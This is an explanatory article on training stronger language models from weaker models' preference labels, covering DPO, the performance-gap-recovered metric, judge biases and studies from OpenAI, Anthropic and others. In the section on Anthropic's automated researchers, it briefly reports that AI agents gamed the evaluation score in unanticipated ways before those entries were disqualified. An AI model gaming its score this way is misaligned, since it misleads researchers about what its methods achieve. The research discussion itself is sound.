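# Weak-to-strong preference learning: training a stronger language model on a weaker model's feedback

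## What weak feedback is and how its success is measured

Weak-to-strong preference learning is a family of methods for training a language model on feedback from a less capable one. It adapts techniques that developers first built for human feedback, in which people compare a chatbot's answers and training moves the chatbot towards the answers they prefer. In the weak-to-strong version, a smaller or less able model compares the answers instead. Researchers study this partly because such a model costs far less than human labellers, and partly because it resembles a future they expect, in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

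In the simplest case, a small model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. It does this for tens of thousands of prompts, and a much larger model trains on the picks. Researchers then test whether the large model follows instructions better than the small one, and whether it follows them as well as it would have if trained on human labels. A large model may easily outperform a tiny supervisor and still perform much worse than it would have with human labels.

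### From preference pairs to a trained model

Preference learning trains a model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, where the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on chatbots' answers. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the human rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

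Before preference training, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. This teaches it to follow instructions in the expected style. But good examples are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is often no single right answer to copy. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

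Turning comparisons into a training signal takes some assumption about where preferences come from. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives every answer a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

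If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can show only differences in reward. A score of 4.8 is meaningful only relative to another answer's score on the same scale.

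A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training makes that number behave like the Bradley–Terry reward by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the preference pairs. During reinforcement learning, the chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

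Left alone, this process drifts towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore add a penalty for straying from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after SFT:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of distance.

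*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its derivation also shows how to use any preference-trained model as a judge.

Start from the penalised objective and divide it by $-\beta$. The task becomes minimising the KL divergence from the reference model minus the average reward divided by $\beta$, or $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]/\beta$. Now define a new distribution,

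$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With this substitution the quantity to minimise equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

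Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. The remaining term, $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, is the implicit reward. It is high if preference training made the answer more likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and training has tripled the probability of one answer and halved that of another. The implicit rewards then differ by $\log 6$, so the model's odds of preferring the first answer are 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 per cent.

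Write $h_\theta(y)$ for the implicit reward that the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives to an answer $y$. Putting it into the reward model's loss yields the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each training step raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order.

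### What a weak model can supply, and what makes it weak

In most of the research, the weak supervisor labels existing pairs of answers. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a small model with DPO on human-labelled pairs. They then computed its implicit reward for both answers in each unlabelled pair and marked the higher-scoring one as chosen. The strong student trained on these weak labels exactly as it would have on human ones. Such labels record which answer scored higher, but not by how much.

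A developer can keep the margin by passing on the weak model's change in probabilities directly. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024), for instance, uses the log ratio of a small model's probabilities after and before preference training as the large model's reward. A weak model can also write answers for the pairs. It then doesn't need to judge them, since the developer can decide by rule whether its answer is marked preferred or rejected, and the student learns from the weak model's text as well as from a ranking.

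"Weak" has several meanings in this literature. A model may have few parameters, do badly at most tasks, or be poor at telling a good answer from a bad one, and a model that is weak in one sense need not be weak in the others. Tao and Li trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter student on labels from GPT-4 and on labels from a 125-million-parameter model with far less general ability. In some cases, the small model's labels gave the better result. The small model had been trained on human labels from the dataset in question, while GPT-4 worked from a written prompt, so the small model may have been better suited to judging that data.

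A model can also be capable in general but poor at judging. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 misgraded answers to elementary maths problems it could solve when asked separately, because the wrong answers misled it. In a small test on ten maths questions, it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when the researchers had it solve each problem first and gave it that solution as a reference.

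### Three models and the performance gap recovered

Measuring how much a student gained from weak supervision requires a comparison. Most studies use the design from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels to make the weak supervisor, then have it label examples it did not train on. A large model, the strong student, trains on those weak labels. A second copy of the large model trains on the correct labels, and its performance is the strong ceiling. In preference learning, the labels treated as correct are usually human judgments.

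The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the other two:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}.$$

In a hypothetical example, the weak supervisor picks the human-preferred answer in 64 per cent of test pairs, the student in 70 per cent and the ceiling in 74 per cent. The student has gained 6 of a possible 10 points, so the PGR is 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student's accuracy equals its supervisor's and 1 if it equals the ceiling's. It can exceed 1 if human labels are so noisy that weak labels train the student better.

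PGR can also be negative. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) report a case on BoolQ, a set of reading questions, where the supervisor scored 64.91 per cent, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 62.22 and the ceiling was 89.91. The PGR was about −0.11 because the large model, trained on weak labels with that method, did worse than the small one.

Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the accuracy differences it compares. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Lang and colleagues trained the same large model under two supervisors. The model was 13.2 points more accurate than its supervisor when trained under the weaker one, and 4.3 points more accurate when trained under the stronger one. The PGRs were almost the same, at 0.46 and 0.45, but the model's final accuracy was 77.9 per cent with the weaker supervisor and 88.1 per cent with the stronger,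 a difference that matters to anyone choosing between them. PGR is also unstable when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling. If they are only 2 points apart, 1 point of noise in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5.

### What the scores measure

PGR is calculated from a performance score. For reward models, that score is normally agreement with human labels, meaning the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model gives the human-preferred answer the higher reward. A chat model trained with DPO can be scored the same way, using its implicit reward.

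People disagree with one another, however. Among the judges that Zheng and colleagues recruited, mostly graduate students, two people agreed on 81 per cent of comparisons when neither declared a tie, and on 63 per cent with ties included. Tao and Li call accuracy on such data a questionable metric. In the pairs where their weak supervisor disagreed with the human label, a separate scoring model's preference matched the weak supervisor's 44.3 per cent of the time. This suggests that human labels are noisy, though the scoring model still matched them in most of these pairs. A more important limitation for chat models is that agreement with human labels measures how well a model ranks existing answers, whereas a chat model has to write new ones.

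That separate scoring model was a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for human judges. The idea comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. As they optimised a chat model against a proxy, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, even though the proxy's score looked better. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), earlier work found the same rise and fall in direct methods that use no reward model. A high score from a weak supervisor is therefore poor evidence that its student has improved, and some outside measure is necessary.

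For Gao and colleagues, the gold reward model was correct by definition because it had produced all the labels. Later studies borrow the method without this guarantee. Tao and Li use a gold reward model to compare students trained on human labels with students trained on weak ones, but their gold model is itself a fallible model of human preferences. If its scores happen to agree more with the weak supervisor's labels than with the human ones, weak labels will look better than they are.

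In the remaining measures, a strong language model judges the student's answers. The basic quantity is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Three benchmarks of this kind recur in the literature.

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The judge is known to favour longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own ordinary answers, and its win rate was 22.9 per cent when asked to be concise and 64.3 per cent when asked to be detailed. They then fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero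 gives the length-controlled win rate. This narrowed the range to 41.9 to 51.6 per cent, so length still has some effect. A raw AlpacaEval win rate is therefore weak evidence of better answers if a student has merely learned to write more.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presents Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts filtered from 200,000 queries on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. The judge compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4, in both orders because judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. The prompts are all single-turn and in English, and they lean towards technical problems. Style also affects scores. Asking one Llama model for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for style.

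MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, coding and maths, and GPT-4 grades each reply out of 10. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it largely neglects safety. It also often fails to distinguish between models. Li and colleagues tested 20 well-known models and measured the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals did not overlap on each benchmark. The share was 87.4 per cent on Arena-Hard, 83.2 per cent on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 22.6 per cent on MT-Bench. A gap of 0.1 points on MT-Bench between a student trained on weak labels and one trained on human labels is therefore probably no evidence of a difference.

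The judge's limits apply to all three benchmarks. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with human voters in 85 per cent of untied comparisons, slightly more often than the humans agreed with each other. Judges do worse on harder material. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for such judges, GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard prompt scored between about 51 and 75 depending on the category, while picking between two answers at random would score about 50. A study also risks circularity if it compares weak feedback with GPT-4's feedback and then uses GPT-4 to grade the outcome. Zheng and colleagues saw signs that GPT-4 favours its own answers, though they had too little data to settle the question, and it might also favour the answers of a student trained on its preferences.

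### Two motives that pull apart

Someone who wants cheaper labels should compare the student with one trained on the labels they would otherwise have bought, whether from humans or a stronger model. For this purpose, the supervisor should be small and as good at judging as possible. A 125-million-parameter model that matches human labels on one dataset is a success, even though it learned the task from human labels.

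The other motive, which drove Burns and colleagues, is to learn what happens when people supervise systems whose work they cannot reliably check, such as a million lines of complicated code. The weak model stands in for the people, so it has to be worse at judging than the student could be, and the interesting result is a student that is right where its supervisor was wrong. A small model that has become an expert on one dataset is therefore a poor stand-in. A student that recovers half the gap from a very bad supervisor is encouraging for this purpose, but it is of no use to a developer who could have paid for better labels.

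Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the analogy is imperfect even with a well-chosen supervisor. First, future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, which would make it easier for them to copy their supervisors' mistakes than it is for today's students, which may not represent a small model's errors well. Second, today's large models have already been trained on a great deal of human text at the skill level the experiments try to elicit. The training data may contain no such examples of superhuman skill, which may make that skill harder to elicit with weak labels. With superhuman models, there would also be no correct labels for training a strong ceiling, so nobody could compute the PGR.

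## Reward models trained on weak labels

Reward models offer the simplest test of weak feedback because researchers can score them without having them write anything. Researchers train a reward model on weak labels, then count how often it ranks unseen pairs of answers as people did. When Burns and colleagues ran this test at OpenAI in December 2023, strong models trained on weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap between their weak supervisors and the same strong models trained on correct labels. In April 2026, Anthropic reported recovering nearly all of the gap, but it used small models and relied on correct labels when searching for methods.

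### OpenAI's test on ChatGPT preferences

Burns and colleagues used a private mixture of the datasets OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each item contains a conversation, two candidate replies to its last message and a human labeller's choice between them. The researchers trained the weak supervisor on half of the human choices and had it label the other half. If it scored the two replies $s_1$ and $s_2$, the label was the probability $\sigma(s_2-s_1)$, which was near 0.5 when the supervisor was unsure. The student then trained for one pass through the weakly labelled half.

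All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, which share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. Across the whole study, the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For comparison, the researchers repeated the experiment on 22 sets of yes/no language questions, on topics such as common sense and ethics, and on chess puzzles, in which the model had to name the best next move.

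| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels | What happens as the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when supervisor and student are close in size | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT preferences | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little improvement |

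Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors on preferences, as they did on the other tasks. But the gain was small, and using a supervisor closer in size to the student hardly helped. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models without new techniques. They could not explain why predicting preferences was so much harder than answering the language questions, and they list this as an open problem.

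One problem was that students learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's agreement with human labels often rose early in training, then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the best point raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.05. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" because finding that point requires human labels, which the experiment is meant to do without.

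The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 65 per cent of pairs, a student that is right on every pair would agree with it on exactly 65 per cent, so agreement above that level must include shared errors. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less, even though they had more capacity to copy them. This is encouraging, but PGR on preference data was still not high.

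The researchers tried bootstrapping, in which a tiny model supervises a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next size up, rather than having the tiny model supervise a huge one directly. This improved results only on chess puzzles, where PGR had been high when the student was slightly larger than its supervisor and low when it was much larger. It did not help with preferences, where results had been poor even when the difference in size was small.

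### Letting the student overrule the label

If students copy their supervisors' errors, one solution is to reward them for trusting their own judgement. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss. Take a yes/no question $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the student's probability that the answer is yes and $f_w(x)$ the weak supervisor's. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f_t(x)\big), \qquad \hat f_t(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x)>t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

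Here CE is cross-entropy, which measures how badly the student's probability fits a target. The first term is ordinary training on the weak label. The second uses the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no, as the target. Together they are equivalent to training on the blended target $(1-\alpha)f_w(x)+\alpha\hat f_t(x)$.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training lowers the student's probability towards 0.3. With a threshold $t$ of 0.5, the student's 0.8 is rounded up to 1. If $\alpha=0.75$, the value Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, the target becomes $0.25\times0.3+0.75\times1=0.825$, so training slightly raises the student's probability instead.

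This could easily entrench bad guesses early in training, so the researchers raised $\alpha$ gradually from zero over the first fifth of the run. They also reset the threshold for every batch so that exactly half of the examples counted as yes, which assumes that the two answers are equally common.

The published results for this loss are on the language questions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but for smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. The formula could apply to preference pairs, since choosing between two replies is also a two-way decision, but the language results are no evidence that it would help there.

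Later tests on smaller open models have not shown a dependable benefit from the confidence loss either. EleutherAI had a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervise Llama 3 8B on 21 language datasets. The loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of them, but a paired $t$-test gave $p=0.135$, which is weak evidence of an average gain. EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues' curves also show little effect at these sizes. The negative PGR on BoolQ that Lang and colleagues report also came from training with this loss.

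Replacing ordinary cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy has had some success on preference data. Ordinary cross-entropy heavily penalises a student for being confident where the weak label points the other way. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the two probabilities in the formula, so the student's own probability becomes the weight. Suppose the weak label gives one answer a 70 per cent chance of being better and the student gives it 2 per cent. The push on the student's reward margin is $0.70-0.02=0.68$ with ordinary cross-entropy, but $0.02\times0.98\times\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.017, with the reverse version. The student can therefore keep its confident disagreements, while its uncertain judgements still move towards the weak label.

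*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) compared the two versions, along with forward and reverse KL divergence, on reward models from the GPT-2 series. The weak model labelled 4,000 examples in each of two datasets, one about harmless answers and the other about helpful ones. The reverse losses did better in most settings. However, GPT-2 models are very small by current standards, and letting the student keep its confident disagreements with the weak model helps only if the student is usually right when it is confident.

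Lang and colleagues address that problem by estimating when the student is right. They train the student to predict P(IK), the "probability that I know" the answer. For training data, they have it answer questions with known answers and record whether each answer is correct. When P(IK) for a new question is above 0.8, they ignore the weak label and train the student on its own answer.

Below 0.8, the method keeps the weak label but adjusts it. It compares the student's internal representation of the question with those of other questions in the batch, then averages their labels, giving more weight to the most similar questions. The final label is 90 per cent the original weak label and 10 per cent this average. If the weak label is yes but most of the similar questions are labelled no, the adjustment moves the label slightly towards no.

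With GPT-2 supervising a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method raised the PGR from 0.46 under plain training to 0.65 on SciQ, from 0.04 to 0.15 on BoolQ, and from 0.21 to 0.35 on CosmosQA, a set of reading questions that require common sense. Selection accounted for more of the benefit than smoothing. In a second experiment with a stronger supervisor, the full method reached a PGR of 0.45 on CosmosQA, compared with 0.38 without smoothing and 0.21 without selection, which was no better than plain training.

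None of these tests used preference data, and applying the method to it would not be straightforward. P(IK) must be learned from questions with known answers, and it transfers unevenly between datasets. A classifier trained on ARC, a set of science exam questions, worked almost as well on SciQ as one trained on SciQ itself. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, it was slightly worse than chance at separating questions the model could answer from those it could not. Human judges also often disagree about preferences, so it is unclear what would count as knowing the answer.

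### Training on the answers first

On preference data, Burns and colleagues got their best result by preparing the student before it saw any weak labels. They suspected that weak supervision works best when the task is salient to the student, meaning that its internal representations already track what the labels describe. For instance, a model that has read many online reviews comes to represent whether a review is positive, even if no one has labelled the reviews. The supervisor then only has to indicate which of these existing representations is relevant.

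The researchers first fine-tuned the student to reproduce the replies in the preference dataset, in order to make the quality of a chatbot's replies more salient to it. This generative fine-tuning used every reply, including those that human raters had ranked worst, and ignored the raters' choices, so in principle it gave the student no information about which replies people preferred. The student then trained on weak labels as before.

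The extra stage increased PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. It also improved models trained on human labels, so Burns and colleagues applied it to the strong ceiling model too. Otherwise, some of the general benefit of training on more chatbot conversations would have looked like better use of weak labels. Adding the "cheating" early stop brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, comparable to the PGR from plain training on the language and chess tasks.

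Burns and colleagues caution that some of the replies in this experiment came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned what a good reply looks like from examples a weak supervisor could never have written. They suggest repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only. They also stress that none of their methods worked in every setting, and describe them as proofs of concept that they would not recommend using in practice.

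A separate experiment on some of the language tasks supports the salience explanation. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations and leaves the model unchanged. With correct labels, a probe on the original student reached 72 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 per cent for fine-tuning the whole model. When they fine-tuned the student on weak labels before training the probe on correct ones, the probe's accuracy rose to 78 per cent, well above that of the student trained on weak labels alone. Fine-tuning on weak labels had apparently made the right distinction easier to find in the model's activations, even though the model's answers did not fully reflect it. Burns and colleagues did not report the same experiment for preferences.

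### Anthropic's automated researchers

The largest reported gain on preference data comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, published by Anthropic in April 2026). The study mainly tested whether AI agents could do alignment research by themselves. It used weak-to-strong learning as the test problem because PGR gives every idea a single numerical score.

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is eight times larger and from a newer generation. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between the two was wide, the small one still did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours. Training pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers. One test set held unseen pairs from the same source. The other came from RM-Bench and RewardBench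 2, two benchmarks for reward models, so that a method couldn't score well just by fitting patterns specific to the training data.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- training the student on all the weak labels;
- training it only on labels about which the supervisor was confident, a signal that confidence-weighted preference optimisation also uses for chat models;
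- unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the student's own judgements before any fine-tuning;
- critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge.

The best PGR was 0.23. This is higher than Burns and colleagues' typical 0.1, but established methods still recovered less than a quarter of the gap on preferences. The modest result for confident labels is also unsurprising, because Burns and colleagues had found that keeping only the most confident labels on language and chess tasks helped when the weak labels were about 60 per cent accurate, but not when they were 70 to 80 per cent accurate.

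Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel. Each had its own computing environment and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and could read the others' findings and reuse their code. They sent predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. After five days and 800 combined agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, their best method reached 0.97. The agents were free to invent methods, while the human baseline came from a week of tuning published ones, so the two figures are not a like-for-like comparison of people and AI. They do show how much of the performance gap those published methods had left unrecovered for this pair of models.

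Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs ranging from 0.62 to 0.93. The method that reached 0.97 is not among them. Four of the five use information from the student to decide how much to trust each weak label, and the fifth uses the supervisor's confidence.

The method that scored 0.93 shows the student each pair of answers in both orders and searches its internal activations for a direction that reverses when the answers swap places. A direction that tracks which answer is better should reverse in this way, and finding it requires no labels. The search doesn't establish which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the orientation that agrees with most of the weak labels. Training then gives much more weight to pairs where the direction and the weak label agree.

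In its last stage, the method makes small random changes to the student's trainable parameters and moves towards those that make its judgements more confident and more consistent. If $p_{AB}$ is the student's probability that A is better when A comes first, and $p_{BA}$ is its probability that B is better when B comes first, consistency is $1-|p_{AB}-(1-p_{BA})|$. A student that gives A a 90 per cent chance in both orders scores 1. One that always gives the first answer a 90 per cent chance scores 0.2, because it is reacting to position. The method repeats the whole procedure with 16 random seeds and combines the results after discarding outliers. The weak labels still influence the result, but much less than in plain training.

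Another method, which reached 0.78, treats each weak label as evidence from an unreliable witness. It begins by asking the untrained student to choose between the answers, using several prompts and both orders. It then estimates how often the supervisor errs on pairs of each kind, taking into account how confident the supervisor is and whether the student's choices are stable. Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose the student's choices suggest an 80 per cent chance that A is better, the weak label says B, and the supervisor is wrong on 40 per cent of such pairs. The probability that A is better is then

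$$\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6}\approx0.73,$$

so the method in effect overrules the label. With a supervisor that erred on only 10 per cent of such pairs, the probability would be about 0.31, and the weak label would win. The student trains on these revised probabilities. The method then repeats the estimate with the student's improved judgements and trains again, a procedure known as expectation–maximisation (EM).

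The three remaining methods change how the student uses the labels:

- One scored 0.75 by keeping only half of the examples. It favoured those whose weak label the student's representations could predict, and those whose near neighbours had the same label, an idea close to Lang and colleagues' smoothing.
- Another reached 0.68 by training first on the labels the supervisor was most sure of, and then on all of them at half the learning rate.
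- The last, at 0.62, measured how much the student's error on each example fell during a trial run. Where it had barely fallen, the method treated the label as probable noise and moved it towards 0.5.

These scores need some discounting because the server calculated PGR from the correct labels and the agents could submit as often as they liked. Although each student was trained on weak labels, the agents could choose between methods using scores based on the correct ones. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, the data that researchers use to choose between methods. After hundreds of hours of trial and error, some of the improvement may come from choices that happened to suit these test pairs. The agents also gamed the score in several ways the researchers had not anticipated, though Anthropic says it detected and disqualified those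 entries.

Someone supervising a superhuman model would have no such server. EleutherAI had already argued from its own mixed results that weak-to-strong learning needs a more reliable source of validation than the weak supervisor, because methods that help on one dataset can do harm on another. So it matters a great deal whether a method found with the help of correct labels still works on a new problem.

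Wen and colleagues tested this by applying two of the methods to tasks the agents had not used to develop them. The tasks were checking answers to maths problems and checking computer code. The researchers allowed themselves to adjust settings such as the learning rate but not the methods. According to the accompanying announcement, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human-tuned baseline for code. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. This method depended heavily on the student's judgements before fine-tuning, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

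The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using a preference dataset for helpful chat and Anthropic's production training system. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The announcement calls this the agents' "most effective" method, but the technical account identifies it as the EM method, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. If the technical account is right, nobody has reported a test at that scale of the method that had a PGR of 0.97.

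Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step of the method. When they asked the base model to pick between two answers, its preferences were too faint to correct many labels. They asked only for a single-letter choice, and think the model might have shown stronger preferences if it had reasoned first. This is plausible, but they have not tested it. The failure also fits the salience explanation, since a method that uses the student's own preferences to correct weak labels cannot correct many if those preferences are hard to elicit.

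Anthropic later reported more success with a production-scale model on a different problem. Claude Sonnet 5 devised fixes for alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The winning fix used about 2,000 training examples built from templates or public datasets, so the result is not evidence about weak preference labels.

### From ranking answers to writing them

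A PGR of 0.97 on preference data means only that the student ranks existing answers almost as well as the strong ceiling. This is useful for ranking tasks, such as picking the best of several replies or filtering training data. It doesn't measure accuracy on pairs from other sources, which *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests for reward models trained on weak labels. Most developers, though, want a reward model for training a chat model, and agreement with preference labels is a less reliable guide to how well it will do that.

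Agreement doesn't measure the size of the reward difference between two replies. Suppose a chat model is equally likely to give a good reply or a bad one, and two reward models both rank the good one higher, the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.5. They have the same agreement score, but they train very different chat models. The chat model that maximises the penalised objective used in most preference training multiplies each reply's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales. With $\beta=0.1$, the first reward model raises the good reply's share from 50 to about 52 per cent, while the second raises it to about 99 per cent. A method that changes the student's confidence can therefore change the resulting chat model without changing the student's agreement score.

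The kind of error matters too. A reward model that errs at random on a quarter of pairs gives a chat model little to exploit, but if it errs equally often because it overrates long answers, the chat model can easily raise its score by writing more. Burns and colleagues note that weak supervisors' errors depend on the example, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise, and students partly copy them. Reinforcement learning also leads the chat model to write replies unlike those in the test pairs, and the agreement score doesn't show whether the reward model scores such replies correctly. This is how the chat models in Gao and colleagues' experiments could get worse while their proxy rewards improved.

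*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models. Burns and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning step, and list as an open question whether a reward model trained on weak labels would still work well when used for it. Anthropic's study likewise scored its students on choosing between answers. Researchers have to train a chat model on weak labels and judge what it writes to learn whether the labels improve it.

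## Chat models trained on weak labels instead of human labels

Chat models trained on a small model's labels have scored about as well as chat models trained on human labels. Tao and Li showed this with a supervisor of 125 million parameters and students up to a hundred times larger. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) reported that weak labels usually do better than human ones if training gives more weight to labels the supervisor assigns with high confidence. These results seem to conflict with Burns and colleagues' finding that weak labels recover only about a tenth of the performance gap on preferences. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things, and partly because human labels helped surprisingly little in some of the newer experiments, which made them easy to match.

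### How a 125-million-parameter model labels the data

Tao and Li worked mainly with HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. After removing long examples they had about 100,000 training pairs. They kept the human labels on one half and hid them on the other, then proceeded in five steps:

1. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, the smallest in a family of open models from 2022, to reproduce the human-chosen answers in the labelled half. The result served as the supervisor's reference model.
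2. They trained this model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same human-labelled pairs.
3. For each pair in the other half, they computed the supervisor's implicit reward for both answers and marked the higher-scoring answer as chosen.
4. They fine-tuned the student to reproduce these weakly chosen answers, which gave the student its own reference model.
5. They trained the student with DPO on the weakly labelled pairs.

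For comparison, another copy of the student was trained on the same 50,000 pairs with the original human labels. The labels determine which answers a student imitates during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and which answers DPO then makes more likely.

After training, the students answered test prompts, and a gold reward model built on Mistral-7B scored their answers. Tao and Li repeated the experiment on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries that people had compared for quality. They scored this run with a different gold reward model, so the scores on the two datasets are not comparable.

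| Student | HH-RLHF, weak labels | HH-RLHF, human labels | TL;DR, weak labels | TL;DR, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 | 3.29 | 2.71 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 | 3.76 | 3.45 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 | 4.03 | 3.83 |
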